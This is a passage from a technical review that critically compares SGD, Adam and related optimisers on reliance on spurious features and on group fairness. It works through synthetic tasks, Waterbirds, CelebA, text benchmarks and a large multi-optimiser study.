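On the original images, both networks scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing in their worst group. Adam's network scored 14.17%, which was better than SGD's, but it still predicted the label that matched the digit on about six out of seven images in that group. Neither network could be deployed where digits and vehicles disagree.

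The decoded scores are very different. Even SGD's network classified 71% of its worst group correctly after retraining. Its earlier layers had learned a good deal about vehicles, but its original last layer gave almost all the weight to the digit. Adam's earlier layers held more usable information about the vehicle, and its worst-group error after retraining was 15%, about half of SGD's 29%.

At 99% correlation, only the scores after retraining show a clear difference between the optimisers. Both networks initially got essentially every conflicting image in their worst group wrong, but after retraining, Adam's network was ahead by 11 points. Making the spurious feature more reliable had almost completely stopped Adam's network from *using* the vehicle, though that network had still *learned* more about the vehicle than SGD's had.

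Adam therefore has a substantial advantage at both correlations when one layer is retrained on balanced data. Without retraining, it has a small advantage at 95% and none at 99%. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test measured only which features their networks used, so the networks may still have learned something about vehicles.

The near-zero core-only scores are consistent with the much higher decoded ones. A network that gave the same answer to every image with a black top half would be right on half the images overall, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

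A larger network, ResNet-34, showed a similar pattern. At 95% correlation, its decoded accuracy was 59.25% with SGD and 82.68% with Adam. At 99%, SGD scored slightly higher on the original images (0.16% against 0.08%), but decoded accuracy was again much higher with Adam, at 69.11% against 47.60%.

### Staircase functions

The last synthetic task replaces images with strings of 50 bits, each 1 or −1. The designer can then say exactly how complex each feature is. The core feature is a staircase function of eight bits, which for $d$ bits equals 1 if

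$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d \ge 0$$

and −1 otherwise. Each new term multiplies the previous one by one more bit.

With three bits, the sum is $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. The string (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the answer is 1. The string (1, −1, 1) gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the answer is −1. Across all eight strings, the answer is the first bit, unless the second bit is −1 and the third is 1, in which case it is the opposite of the first bit.

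A network could therefore get six of the eight strings right by copying the first bit, but would need the other two bits to get the rest right. With eight bits, the network has more such exceptions to learn, and each depends on a combination of bits.

The spurious feature is a single bit that matches the label in 90% of examples. The other 41 bits are random. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a narrow three-layer network on 10,000 examples and compared the optimisers at the lowest training loss that both reached. They measured test accuracy and decoded correlations, which compare a retrained last layer's predictions with the true values of the core function or the spurious bit. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no relation.

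| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 89.58% | 97.87% |
| Decoded core correlation | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Decoded spurious correlation | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The test examples appear to have the same 90% correlation as the training examples. If so, a network that copied the spurious bit would score about 90%, so SGD's accuracy is not evidence that its network used the core feature. The network's core correlation of 0.51 is better evidence that it had learned part of the function, because always answering with the first core bit would give a core correlation of only about 0.27.

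By the end of training, Adam's network had learned most of the core function and lost much of the information about the spurious bit. Vasudeva and colleagues' training curves show that both optimisers learned the spurious bit early. SGD then slowly learned some of the core function while keeping the bit, whereas Adam soon discarded the bit as it learned the core function.

On this task, Adam learns the simpler feature first, but its final function shows much less simplicity bias. Stopping Adam very early would therefore give a network that had learned little besides the spurious bit. This order of learning differs from the linear theory of sign descent, in which features grow at the same rate from the beginning.

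The headline comparison uses the starting weights that produced the largest gap in accuracy. Vasudeva and colleagues also tried three other choices:

| Starting weights | Test accuracy, SGD and Adam | Core correlation, SGD and Adam | Spurious correlation, SGD and Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard size | 89.58% and 97.87% | 0.51 and 0.87 | 0.78 and 0.36 |
| Normal, a tenth of that size | 96.08% and 97.77% | 0.79 and 0.87 | 0.77 and 0.42 |
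| Normal, a hundredth of that size | 95.00% and 98.13% | 0.75 and 0.89 | 0.95 and 0.40 |
| Uniform, PyTorch's default | 95.61% and 97.29% | 0.75 and 0.84 | 0.54 and 0.42 |

Adam beat SGD on every measure in every row, but with the default starting weights it led in accuracy by only 1.7 points, less than the spread of SGD's results across the five runs. Changing the starting weights hardly affected Adam's results but affected SGD's a lot, so part of the 8-point headline gap comes from starting weights that suited SGD poorly.

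A harder core function made the difference large again. With nine core bits and the default starting weights, the core correlation was 0.23 for SGD and 0.70 for Adam. SGD's network had learned no more about the core function than the first bit alone would provide.

### Tuning and the choice of tasks

The Boolean comparison controls best for learning rate, because Vasudeva and colleagues searched over rates for each optimiser. For the other two tasks, they report a single rate per optimiser. On the patched digits they used 0.1 for SGD and 0.001 for Adam, and on Dominoes 0.001 for SGD and 0.0001 for Adam. Equal rates would not have been fairer, since the two optimisers take steps of very different sizes at the same rate. But without a search, we cannot tell whether SGD performed close to its best.

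This matters most for Dominoes. ResNets trained from random weights with SGD commonly start at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the rate in this experiment. SGD's learning rate can change how much a network relies on spurious features, so its near-zero scores may be partly due to the low rate. Trying other learning rates and momentum values for SGD on the same images would test this directly.

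The cluster simulations also used unusual settings for Adam. Both averaging constants were 0.9999, so Adam averaged gradients over many more steps than it does with the usual $\beta_1=0.9$. Vasudeva and colleagues say that the results extend to other values.

The choice of tasks favours Adam more systematically than the tuning does. In all three tasks with a spurious feature, the core feature is the complex one, so an optimiser that learns more complex features will look more reliable. Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose settings where simplicity bias is harmful, and that a preference for simple features can improve accuracy on data like the training data. They say they are not claiming that either optimiser is always better.

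One way to test that caution would be to reverse the roles, so that the label depends on a single bit and a staircase function of eight other bits matches it 90% of the time. SGD's preference for the simple feature should then protect it from relying on the spurious function, which Adam would have more opportunity to learn. Zou and colleagues' model of noisy image patches has a similar structure, with a core feature in one entry and misleading information spread over many, and Adam did worse on it. Vasudeva and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds and similar datasets doesn't test this reversal, because they describe the spurious feature in each dataset as the simpler one.

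## Photographs and texts with known spurious attributes

Vasudeva and colleagues also compared SGD and Adam on two sets of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA, and two sets of texts, MultiNLI and CivilComments. For the photographs, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet. For the texts, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on books and Wikipedia. They averaged the results for each optimiser over four runs.

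### SGD and Adam on the four benchmarks

The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the spread over the four runs after each ± sign.

| Benchmark | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95 ± 0.94 | 73.44 ± 2.57 | 85.74 ± 0.34 | 86.33 ± 1.09 |
| CelebA | 67.64 ± 3.09 | 68.19 ± 2.66 | 93.73 ± 0.32 | 94.10 ± 1.11 |
| MultiNLI | 54.38 ± 1.59 | 67.21 ± 1.93 | 80.17 ± 0.78 | 81.78 ± 0.16 |
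| CivilComments | 43.72 ± 4.22 | 69.64 ± 2.18 | 72.99 ± 1.68 | 83.71 ± 0.98 |

Adam has the higher mean in every row, but chance could easily explain the differences on the photographs. If the spreads are standard deviations, Adam's worst-group lead is about 1.1 standard errors on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. If the worst group in CelebA is the 180 blond men in the test set, a lead of 0.55 points amounts to one photograph. On the texts, Adam's leads of 13 and 26 points are each about ten standard errors.

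Vasudeva and colleagues say their image results challenge the common view that SGD generalises better than Adam on images. They trained ResNets on three image datasets, and only the Dominoes results clearly support their claim.

On MultiNLI, SGD's network did much worse on one group even though its average was only 1.6 points lower, which suggests that it relied more on negation words. On CivilComments, SGD's average was 11 points lower. A classifier that has learned a task poorly can have a bad worst group without relying more on the spurious feature, so the larger worst-group gap on CivilComments is weaker evidence about reliance.

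(Vasudeva and colleagues describe the averages as group-balanced, but the CelebA averages can't weight the four groups equally. With one group at 67.64%, such an average could be at most 91.9%.)

### The settings behind the comparison

For the photographs, Vasudeva and colleagues took SGD's learning rates from earlier work, 0.001 for Waterbirds and 0.0001 for CelebA, with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For Adam they tried two learning rates and two weight decays on each dataset. This favours Adam, because a search of the same size might have raised SGD's scores by about a point, which is roughly the gap between the two optimisers.

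Weight decay alone can have a larger effect than the choice between Adam and SGD. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA with a range of weight decays. Worst-group accuracy was lowest with no weight decay, about 5 points below the best setting. This gap is nine times Adam's lead over SGD on the same dataset.

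On CelebA, both optimisers used a learning rate of 0.0001, but Adam probably took larger steps. Adam moves a weight by about 0.0001 when its gradient is steady. SGD moves it by 0.0001 times the gradient, or ten times that with momentum, and most gradient entries in a large network are far below 0.1. SGD's network therefore probably stayed closer to the pretrained weights. This could have hurt it by making it less able to learn about hair, or helped it by limiting its opportunity to learn the correlation with gender.

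Vasudeva and colleagues kept the models with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. Selecting models this way tends to raise both optimisers' scores and can hide a difference that appears only late in training. It also favours an optimiser whose worst-group accuracy fluctuates a lot, because its highest accuracy is then further above its typical accuracy. Adam's results varied more than SGD's between runs on Waterbirds and slightly less on CelebA, so it isn't clear which optimiser gained more.

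The settings are a bigger concern for the texts. The search covered two learning rates for Adam but only one for SGD, 0.001, with or without momentum. The final CivilComments results for SGD come from runs without momentum. When the gradient is steady, a momentum of 0.9 makes steps ten times as long, so the weights of the CivilComments network may have changed much more slowly than those of the MultiNLI network.

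Researchers usually train BERT with Adam or AdamW because SGD often makes slow progress on transformers. The text comparison may therefore partly measure how far training with SGD progressed in the available time. Raising SGD's learning rate until its models fitted the training data as well as Adam's would separate the effect of slow training from a preference for spurious features. Naganuma and colleagues trained many more models and found the opposite result on CivilComments.

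### Gaps between demographic groups

Kolahdouzi, Gunes and Etemad (2025), in *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, compared optimisers on group fairness, meaning how evenly a classifier treats people of different genders, ages or races. They used three measures, each a ratio between the worst-treated and best-treated groups, with 100% meaning equal treatment:

- Equal opportunity compares how often the classifier recognises members of each class, after adding these rates up over the classes.
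- Equalised odds compares both correct recognitions and false alarms, class by class, and reports the lowest ratio.
- Demographic parity compares how often the classifier predicts each class for each group, whether or not the predictions are correct.

Reliance on a spurious feature can directly cause a fairness gap. In CelebA's hair-colour task, a network that treats being male as evidence against blond hair will miss more blond men than blond women. A gap can also arise without such reliance, for example if one group's photographs are fewer or blurrier. Conversely, a network that relies on lighting to recognise a smile may misclassify men and women equally often.

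The choice of measure also matters. Blond hair is only about a twelfth as common among the men in CelebA as among the women, so a perfect hair-colour classifier would score only about 8% on demographic parity. A classifier that relies heavily on gender can still score 100% on equal opportunity. This would happen if it correctly classified 90% of blond women and 55% of other women, but 50% of blond men and 95% of other men, because the two percentages add up to 145 for each gender. The same classifier would score about 11% on equalised odds, because it wrongly calls 45% of the other women blond and only 5% of the other men.

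#### The argument for RMSProp

Kolahdouzi and colleagues proved two theorems about a single training step on one example. Let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the gradients if that example comes from group 0 or group 1. Under SGD, the two possible updates differ by $\eta\|g_0-g_1\|$. RMSProp first multiplies each entry $j$ of the gradient by approximately

$$D_{jj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_0(\mu_{0j}^2+\sigma_{0j}^2)+p_1(\mu_{1j}^2+\sigma_{1j}^2)+\epsilon}}$$

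where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the training data, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that gradient entry within each group. If every $D_{jj}$ is below 1, the difference between the updates is smaller under RMSProp, which Kolahdouzi and colleagues interpret as fairer treatment. The second theorem uses the same condition to show that RMSProp has a lower upper bound on how much one step can widen the demographic-parity gap.

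The condition holds only if the typical gradient entry is larger than 1. Kolahdouzi and colleagues meet it by setting the noise variance to about 1 for single-example batches. In a network with 25 million weights, roughly the size of ResNet-50, the gradient would then have a length of about 5,000, far longer than usual. If the typical entry were 0.01, $D_{jj}$ would be 100, and RMSProp would make the difference between the updates a hundred times *larger* at the same learning rate.

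Comparing the optimisers at the same learning rate is also misleading. If every $D_{jj}$ had the same value $d$, RMSProp would be identical to SGD with a learning rate of $\eta d$, and the first theorem would show only that shorter steps differ less. In their experiments, Kolahdouzi and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 for SGD and from 0.00001 to 0.01 for the adaptive methods. A further limitation is that the second theorem bounds changes in either direction, so it also lowers the limit on how much one step can reduce the gap.

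Another theorem concerns long training of a model with a single weight $w$. Group 0's loss is lowest at $w=1$ and group 1's at $w=-1$, so $w=0$ treats them equally. If only 10% of the examples come from group 0, both optimisers settle around −0.8, so RMSProp is no fairer on average. But it varies more widely around that value and so comes near zero more often. In 1,000 simulated runs with a learning rate of 0.1, about 10% of the RMSProp runs were within 0.2 of zero, while SGD rarely came that close.

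The formulas in the proof predict that SGD would scatter just as widely with a learning rate of about 0.167. But RMSProp still had the advantage in simulations at two other pairs of learning rates where the formulas predict the opposite. The simulated advantage must therefore depend partly on something the formulas leave out.

#### The experiments on faces and everyday scenes

The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems. Kolahdouzi and colleagues trained classifiers on three datasets:

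- On CelebA, the classifier decided whether a person looked happy, and the groups were defined by gender or age.
- On FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs of faces, it predicted gender, and the groups were defined by race or age.
- On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it identified objects, and the groups were defined by whether captions mentioned a man or a woman.

The experiments used a small vision transformer, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network. Adam beat SGD on equalised odds for every combination of network, dataset and attribute. The table gives the vision transformer's scores on CelebA after a search over learning rate, decay rate and batch size. RMSProp's scores were within 0.4 points of Adam's.

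| Measure | Gender, SGD | Gender, Adam | Age, SGD | Age, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 96.60 | 99.90 | 97.77 | 99.10 |
| Equalised odds | 62.66 | 65.21 | 68.40 | 72.34 |
| Demographic parity | 60.80 | 73.50 | 95.40 | 98.20 |

Kolahdouzi and colleagues also trained the transformer on CelebA ten times with each optimiser. Most of the p-values for the difference from SGD were about 0.001, the smallest value a one-sided test on ten pairs of runs can give. If the test was one-sided, the adaptive method was fairer in every pair in those comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference, although the choice of settings could still have affected it.

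Momentum is one such setting, and SGD apparently had none in the main comparison. In a separate experiment that tuned only the learning rate, SGD with momentum scored 69.50% on demographic parity for gender, which closes about two-thirds of the 12.7-point gap. It did no better than plain SGD on the other two measures.

On FairFace, some of the difference may reflect overall accuracy. The vision transformer classified 92.20% of the images correctly with Adam and 89.41% with SGD, and the gap for ResNet-18 was about 4 points. When a classifier makes fewer errors, its error rates can't differ as much between groups. On CelebA, the transformer's accuracies were within a point of each other, so accuracy is a less likely explanation there.

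Kolahdouzi and colleagues also removed photographs of men from CelebA, reducing their share from 42% to 22% and then to 2%. RMSProp and SGD differed most at 2%, on both demographic parity and equalised odds. This fits the linear theory, in which gradient descent, unlike sign descent, is slow to learn from rare inputs. But a network that had seen few men might just be worse at classifying their expressions, so the result doesn't show that the network trained with SGD used gender as a cue for happiness.

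### The optimiser beside methods built for the problem

Switching optimisers takes little effort, so even a small gain could be worthwhile, but dedicated methods usually achieve much more. Kolahdouzi and colleagues tested both approaches on two tables of personal records, COMPAS (criminal defendants) and AdultCensus (census data). The dedicated method was FairBatch, which changes how training examples are sampled from each group. They measured gaps between men and women, so lower values are better.

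| Dataset and measure | SGD | Adam | SGD with FairBatch | Adam with FairBatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 15.19 | 13.99 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 11.80 | 11.49 | 2.60 | 0.86 |
| AdultCensus, equal opportunity | 21.29 | 21.04 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| AdultCensus, demographic parity | 12.42 | 12.19 | 11.79 | 7.00 |

Without FairBatch, Adam reduced the four gaps by 0.2 to 1.2 points. FairBatch with SGD reduced three of them by 9 to 18 points. On the fourth, the demographic parity gap on AdultCensus, FairBatch had little effect with SGD but achieved a 5-point reduction with Adam. The choice of optimiser can therefore affect how well a method such as FairBatch works, even where it makes little difference on its own.

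#### Retraining the last layer

For the benchmarks with spurious features, the most informative comparison is with an earlier method, last-layer retraining. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) build a more robust classifier by refitting only the last layer on group-balanced data, the same procedure used to measure decoded accuracy. They balance the data by keeping every validation example from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.

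A penalty on the absolute size of the new weights pushes many of them to zero, which can remove unnecessary features from the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the weights. They tune only the strength of the penalty.

The table compares worst-group accuracy under this method, ordinary training and Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that gives extra weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. The accuracies come from Kirichenko and colleagues. The last column repeats Adam's lead over SGD in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments.

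| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer retrained | Gain from retraining | Adam's lead over SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 18.0 | 1.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 41.4 | 0.6 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 8.8 | 12.8 |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 14.5 | 25.9 |

On the photographs, retraining the last layer helped far more than switching optimisers. The CelebA comparison exaggerates the difference, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the ordinary model without using group labels. Vasudeva and colleagues did use group labels to choose theirs, and their SGD network scored 67.6%. The 88.3% from last-layer retraining is still about 20 points higher.

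On the text datasets, Adam's lead over SGD is larger than the gain from retraining, but mainly because SGD's scores were so low. SGD scored 54.4% on MultiNLI and 43.7% on CivilComments, both more than 11 points below ordinary training in Kirichenko and colleagues' study. Adam's 67.2% on MultiNLI is close to their ordinary training result. Its 69.6% on CivilComments nearly matches Group DRO, but this comparison is less reliable because the two studies selected models differently and may have defined the groups differently.

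Retraining has two drawbacks that changing the optimiser avoids. It needs held-out examples with group labels, and it lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.3% to 91.3%. This average weights each group by its share of the training data.

#### What the earlier layers had already learned

Retraining one layer can work only if the earlier layers already represent the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, which raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. A second network, trained on images in which the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on the usual test images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the two networks trained with natural backgrounds had learned to recognise birds almost as well as the one trained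 without them.

Izmailov and colleagues found that Group DRO adds little once the last layer is retrained. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After last-layer retraining, the scores were 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across six datasets, no group-robustness method beat ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. These methods mainly changed how much weight the last layer gave to features that ordinary training also learned.

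On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining and the highest afterwards. An optimiser could also change a network's reliance on a spurious feature without changing what the earlier layers represent. On Dominoes, however, Adam kept its lead after retraining. Vasudeva and colleagues don't report results with a retrained last layer for the four benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the gap on the texts comes from the last layer or the earlier ones.

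The earlier layers sometimes limit how much retraining the last layer can reduce a bias. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The network followed shape on 21.4% of them. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%. For a bias like this, the optimiser that trains the earlier layers might matter more than it does on Waterbirds.

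### The contribution of the pretrained weights

ImageNet pretraining alone can give a network features that work well on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a new last layer on balanced Waterbirds images, and obtained a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the Waterbirds training set before retraining the last layer raised this to 92.9%. Fine-tuning, including the choice of optimiser, therefore added less than 5 percentage points.

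Fine-tuning ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, raised the score only from 94% to 94.3%. That version of ImageNet includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds as classes. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, especially for networks with large-scale pretraining.

Fine-tuning contributed more on the other datasets. On CelebA, the best network without fine-tuning reached 88.3%, and the best fine-tuned network reached 92.2%. For many networks, fine-tuning on CelebA also made gender harder to recover from the earlier layers, even though gender correlates with the label in the training data.

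Izmailov and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from random weights. This network did much worse than the pretrained ones on Waterbirds, even after last-layer retraining, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA. They found pretraining crucial on MultiNLI, though the choice of pretraining text had a smaller effect.

These results suggest that SGD and Adam performed so similarly on Waterbirds partly because both started from weights that already represented birds well, which left little to learn. On Dominoes, where training started from random weights, Adam led by almost 14 points after last-layer retraining. But Dominoes also differs from Waterbirds in its images, its features and the learning rate used for Adam, so comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

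The comparison on photographs used the standard ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, which come from training with SGD. The comparison on texts used BERT's pretrained weights, which come from training with Adam. Continuing with the optimiser used in pretraining may be an advantage. If so, it would have helped SGD on the photographs and Adam on the texts.

Izmailov and colleagues varied the starting weights but did not compare optimisers. To separate the two effects, one could train networks with SGD and with Adam, from both random and pretrained weights, tuning each equally thoroughly and retraining its last layer. CelebA would suit this better than Waterbirds because its training set is much larger, so a network can learn useful features from it without pretraining. If Adam did better only from random weights, that would mean pretraining had hidden the optimiser's effect. Similar scores for SGD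 and Adam from both starting points would suggest that the optimiser matters little on such photographs.

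## A comparison of five optimisers across more than 20,000 models

Vasudeva and colleagues tried four combinations of settings per optimiser on each of the two text benchmarks. In an earlier study from 2022, Naganuma and colleagues searched much more widely, training more than 20,000 models. They reached the opposite conclusion, that adaptive methods matched non-adaptive ones on data like the training data but usually did worse once the data changed.

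### The datasets and the search

The study compared three non-adaptive optimisers (plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Nesterov momentum) with two adaptive ones, RMSProp and Adam. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the momentum is about to carry the weights. The study did not include Muon, which did not exist yet.

Seven of the ten datasets come from DomainBed, a collection of image datasets divided into domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Naganuma and colleagues trained on all but one domain of each dataset and tested on the remaining one. The other three datasets are the Backgrounds Challenge, CivilComments and Amazon. In Amazon, a network predicts a customer's star rating from their review. CivilComments and Amazon belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. The researchers also repeated Colored MNIST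 and PACS, two of the DomainBed datasets, with different networks, which brought the number of tasks to 12.

The settings came from a Bayesian search, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the settings most likely to improve on them. The search optimised for accuracy on held-out training data, not directly for performance on the shifted data. Each optimiser had between 200 and 1,160 runs on each of the ten datasets except the Backgrounds Challenge, which included only momentum and Adam because a single model took 256 hours on a graphics processor.

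### The size of the leads

The table compares the best non-adaptive method with the best adaptive one. The accuracies come from the single best run under oracle selection, which uses the test data. The last column gives the lead under selection on held-out training data, averaged over the ten models that score highest on that data. A positive lead favours the non-adaptive methods.

| Task | What changes at test | Non-adaptive | Adaptive | Lead, oracle | Lead, held-out training data |
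|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, small network | Colour correlation reverses | 40.56% | 89.30% | −48.74 | 0.32 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet-20 | Colour correlation reverses | 33.50% | 31.47% | 2.03 | 0.91 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | Backgrounds swapped | 80.09% | 77.90% | 2.19 | 3.44 |
| CivilComments | Worst group only | 60.07% | 46.82% | 13.25 | 17.27 |
| Rotated MNIST | New angle | 95.41% | 96.40% | −0.99 | −2.67 |
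| VLCS | New photo collection | 99.43% | 99.29% | 0.14 | 1.56 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | New style | 89.55% | 89.30% | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| PACS, vision transformer | New style | 91.80% | 91.26% | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Office-Home | New style | 65.01% | 63.82% | 1.19 | 2.56 |
| DomainNet | New style | 62.24% | 58.48% | 3.76 | 2.52 |
| TerraIncognita | New camera location | 63.21% | 62.31% | 0.90 | 2.36 |
| Amazon | Poorly served customers | 54.66% | 53.33% | 1.33 | 1.69 |

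Non-adaptive methods lead on 10 of the 12 tasks under oracle selection and on 11 when models are selected using held-out training data. Naganuma and colleagues describe the count of 11 as a comparison of models with the same in-distribution accuracy, but another of their calculations comes closest to that. It sorts the models into ten bins by in-distribution accuracy and averages the test accuracy in the top bin. By this measure, non-adaptive methods lead on 9 of the 12 tasks, and adaptive methods lead on Rotated MNIST and on Colored MNIST with both networks.

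The counts treat a lead of 0.14 points the same as one of 13.25 points. On VLCS, the oracle lead is about one image in 700. On PACS, Adam's accuracy ranged from 81.20% to 87.06% across three runs that differed only in random seed, so a difference of 0.25 points between two best runs means little. With the same seeds, Momentum's accuracy ranged only from 86.47% to 87.74%. This consistency is a better reason to prefer Momentum on PACS than its slightly higher maximum.

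Amazon's score is the accuracy for the customer at the tenth percentile. Scores of 52.00%, 53.33% and 54.67% correspond to 39, 40 and 41 correct answers out of 75, so the oracle lead appears to be a single review. That lead disappeared when the learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a low value, with momentum, Adam and AdamW all scoring 54.67%. In a separate Amazon test with three seeds each, AdamW and momentum both averaged 53.33%, against 52.67% for Adam.

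The search did not favour non-adaptive methods by giving them many more runs. On PACS, the three non-adaptive methods had 600 runs in total and the two adaptive ones 612. On the Backgrounds Challenge, Adam had 567 runs and momentum 347. On CivilComments, the non-adaptive methods did have more runs, 1,725 against 1,129, but their lead there is too large for the extra runs to explain.

Faster convergence does not seem to explain the results either. If Adam fitted the training data sooner and then overfitted, stopping it earlier should help. Naganuma and colleagues found that early stopping made little difference to the adaptive methods on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. They do not report this check for CivilComments, where the gap is largest.

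### Spurious correlations and other changes

Only four of the 12 tasks clearly test reliance on a spurious feature: the two versions of Colored MNIST, the Backgrounds Challenge and CivilComments. The test images have an unfamiliar style in PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, and an unfamiliar angle in Rotated MNIST, so errors on them need not come from a spurious feature. TerraIncognita is less clear. Its images come from cameras at fixed locations, so a network could learn which animals usually appear against which scenery, but a new location also changes the lighting and viewing angle.

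Under oracle selection, non-adaptive methods lead on three of the four relevant tasks. These four tasks provide much less evidence than readers might infer from the headline count, and they include the largest lead for each type of method.

The Backgrounds Challenge gives the cleanest support for non-adaptive methods. The best models trained with momentum and Adam were equally accurate on the original pictures, so worse overall recognition does not explain Adam's lower score after the swap. The search also capped every optimiser's learning rate at 0.01, which should have hurt momentum more than Adam. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) settled on a range of 0.01 to 1 for momentum with the same network and training set, though with smaller batches.

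Swapping a background also creates visible edges around the object, so part of Adam's deficit could come from greater sensitivity to these edges rather than greater reliance on the background. Pasting each object onto another background from its own class would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would create the same edges but preserve the background's information about the class.

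### The exception on Colored MNIST

On Colored MNIST with the small convolutional network, RMSProp's best run scored 89.30% and Adam's 73.92%, compared with 34.01% for SGD, 34.23% for momentum and 40.56% for Nesterov momentum. This is the largest gap between adaptive and non-adaptive optimisers on any task, and it favours the adaptive ones.

The network has to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. Naganuma and colleagues report flipping 15% of the labels at random, so a network that recognises every digit can match only 85% of the labels. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain. A network that used only colour would therefore have 10% accuracy in the test domain.

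Naganuma and colleagues suggest that adaptive methods did better here by overfitting. Networks trained with these methods reached 100% training accuracy, which requires memorising the flipped labels, and they failed to learn the colour rule. In the 14 Adam runs with the highest test accuracy, training accuracy kept rising while accuracy on held-out training data stayed flat and test accuracy slowly improved. SGD showed no such rise. This fits the theory that Adam is more prone to fitting noise, although that tendency helps on this dataset.

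Memorisation can explain part of the improvement. To fit the training images in which colour points to the wrong label, a network must use something other than colour, which weakens its reliance on that spurious feature. But memorised labels don't help with new images, so a network that had only memorised would guess at test and score about 50%. To score higher, it must also have learned something about the digits' shapes, which could raise its accuracy to as much as 85%. Adam scored 73.92%, between these two figures.

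With roughly 23,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, so luck in the labels cannot account for RMSProp's score of 89.30%, which is 4.3 points above the ceiling. The only other informative feature is colour, and a network that reversed the training association between colour and label would score 90% in the test domain. To reach 89.30%, a network that recognised every digit would still have to follow the reversed colour rule on about 86% of the images where it conflicts with the digit. Nothing in the training data supports that rule, which would be right on only about 15% of the training images.

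The record score therefore cannot come from ignoring colour and classifying by shape. It may come from a failed run that happened to give reversed answers, which oracle selection would pick because it uses only test accuracy. The run's accuracy on the training domains would settle this, since about 15% would mean that the network had learned the colours backwards. If 25% of the labels were flipped, the rate usually given for this dataset, shape would be even harder to credit for the score because the ceiling would be 75%.

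Other figures also suggest that the 89.30% is unrepresentative. Naganuma and colleagues report a mean of 52.82% and a standard deviation of 6.21 points for the ten best RMSProp runs. Ten numbers with that mean and spread cannot include one above 72%, so the 89.30% run must not be among them. There is a similar mismatch on CivilComments, where the average of SGD's ten best runs, 51.81%, is higher than its best single run, 51.66%. The best-run and top-ten figures apparently cover different runs or evaluations.

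The mean of 52.82% and Adam's 52.39% are both close to chance. So typical good runs of the adaptive methods had stopped following colour on most images but had not learned to classify the digits reliably.

The exception disappears when models are selected using held-out training data. All five optimisers then average between 9.84% and 10.40%, almost exactly the score of a network that uses only colour. Networks trained with adaptive methods can therefore learn the colour rule as thoroughly as those trained with the other methods. Without test data for selecting models, someone would have got a network that relied on colour, whichever optimiser they used.

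The result also depends on the network, since momentum slightly outperformed Adam with ResNet-20. Plain SGD may have avoided memorising the labels only because it trained slowly. It had 5,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.01, whereas Choi and colleagues gave it 10,000 steps and rates of 0.01 to 1 for a small convolutional network on a similar task. Rotated MNIST, the other exception, used the same small network and the same cap on the learning rate. SGD reached only 90.00% there, against 95.41% for momentum, which also suggests that its steps were too small.

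### How freely to tune ε

Whether Adam can lose to momentum at all depends partly on what counts as Adam, because a very large $\epsilon$ turns it into SGD with momentum. In Naganuma and colleagues' version, $\epsilon$ stands outside the square root, so the step is

$$-\alpha_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

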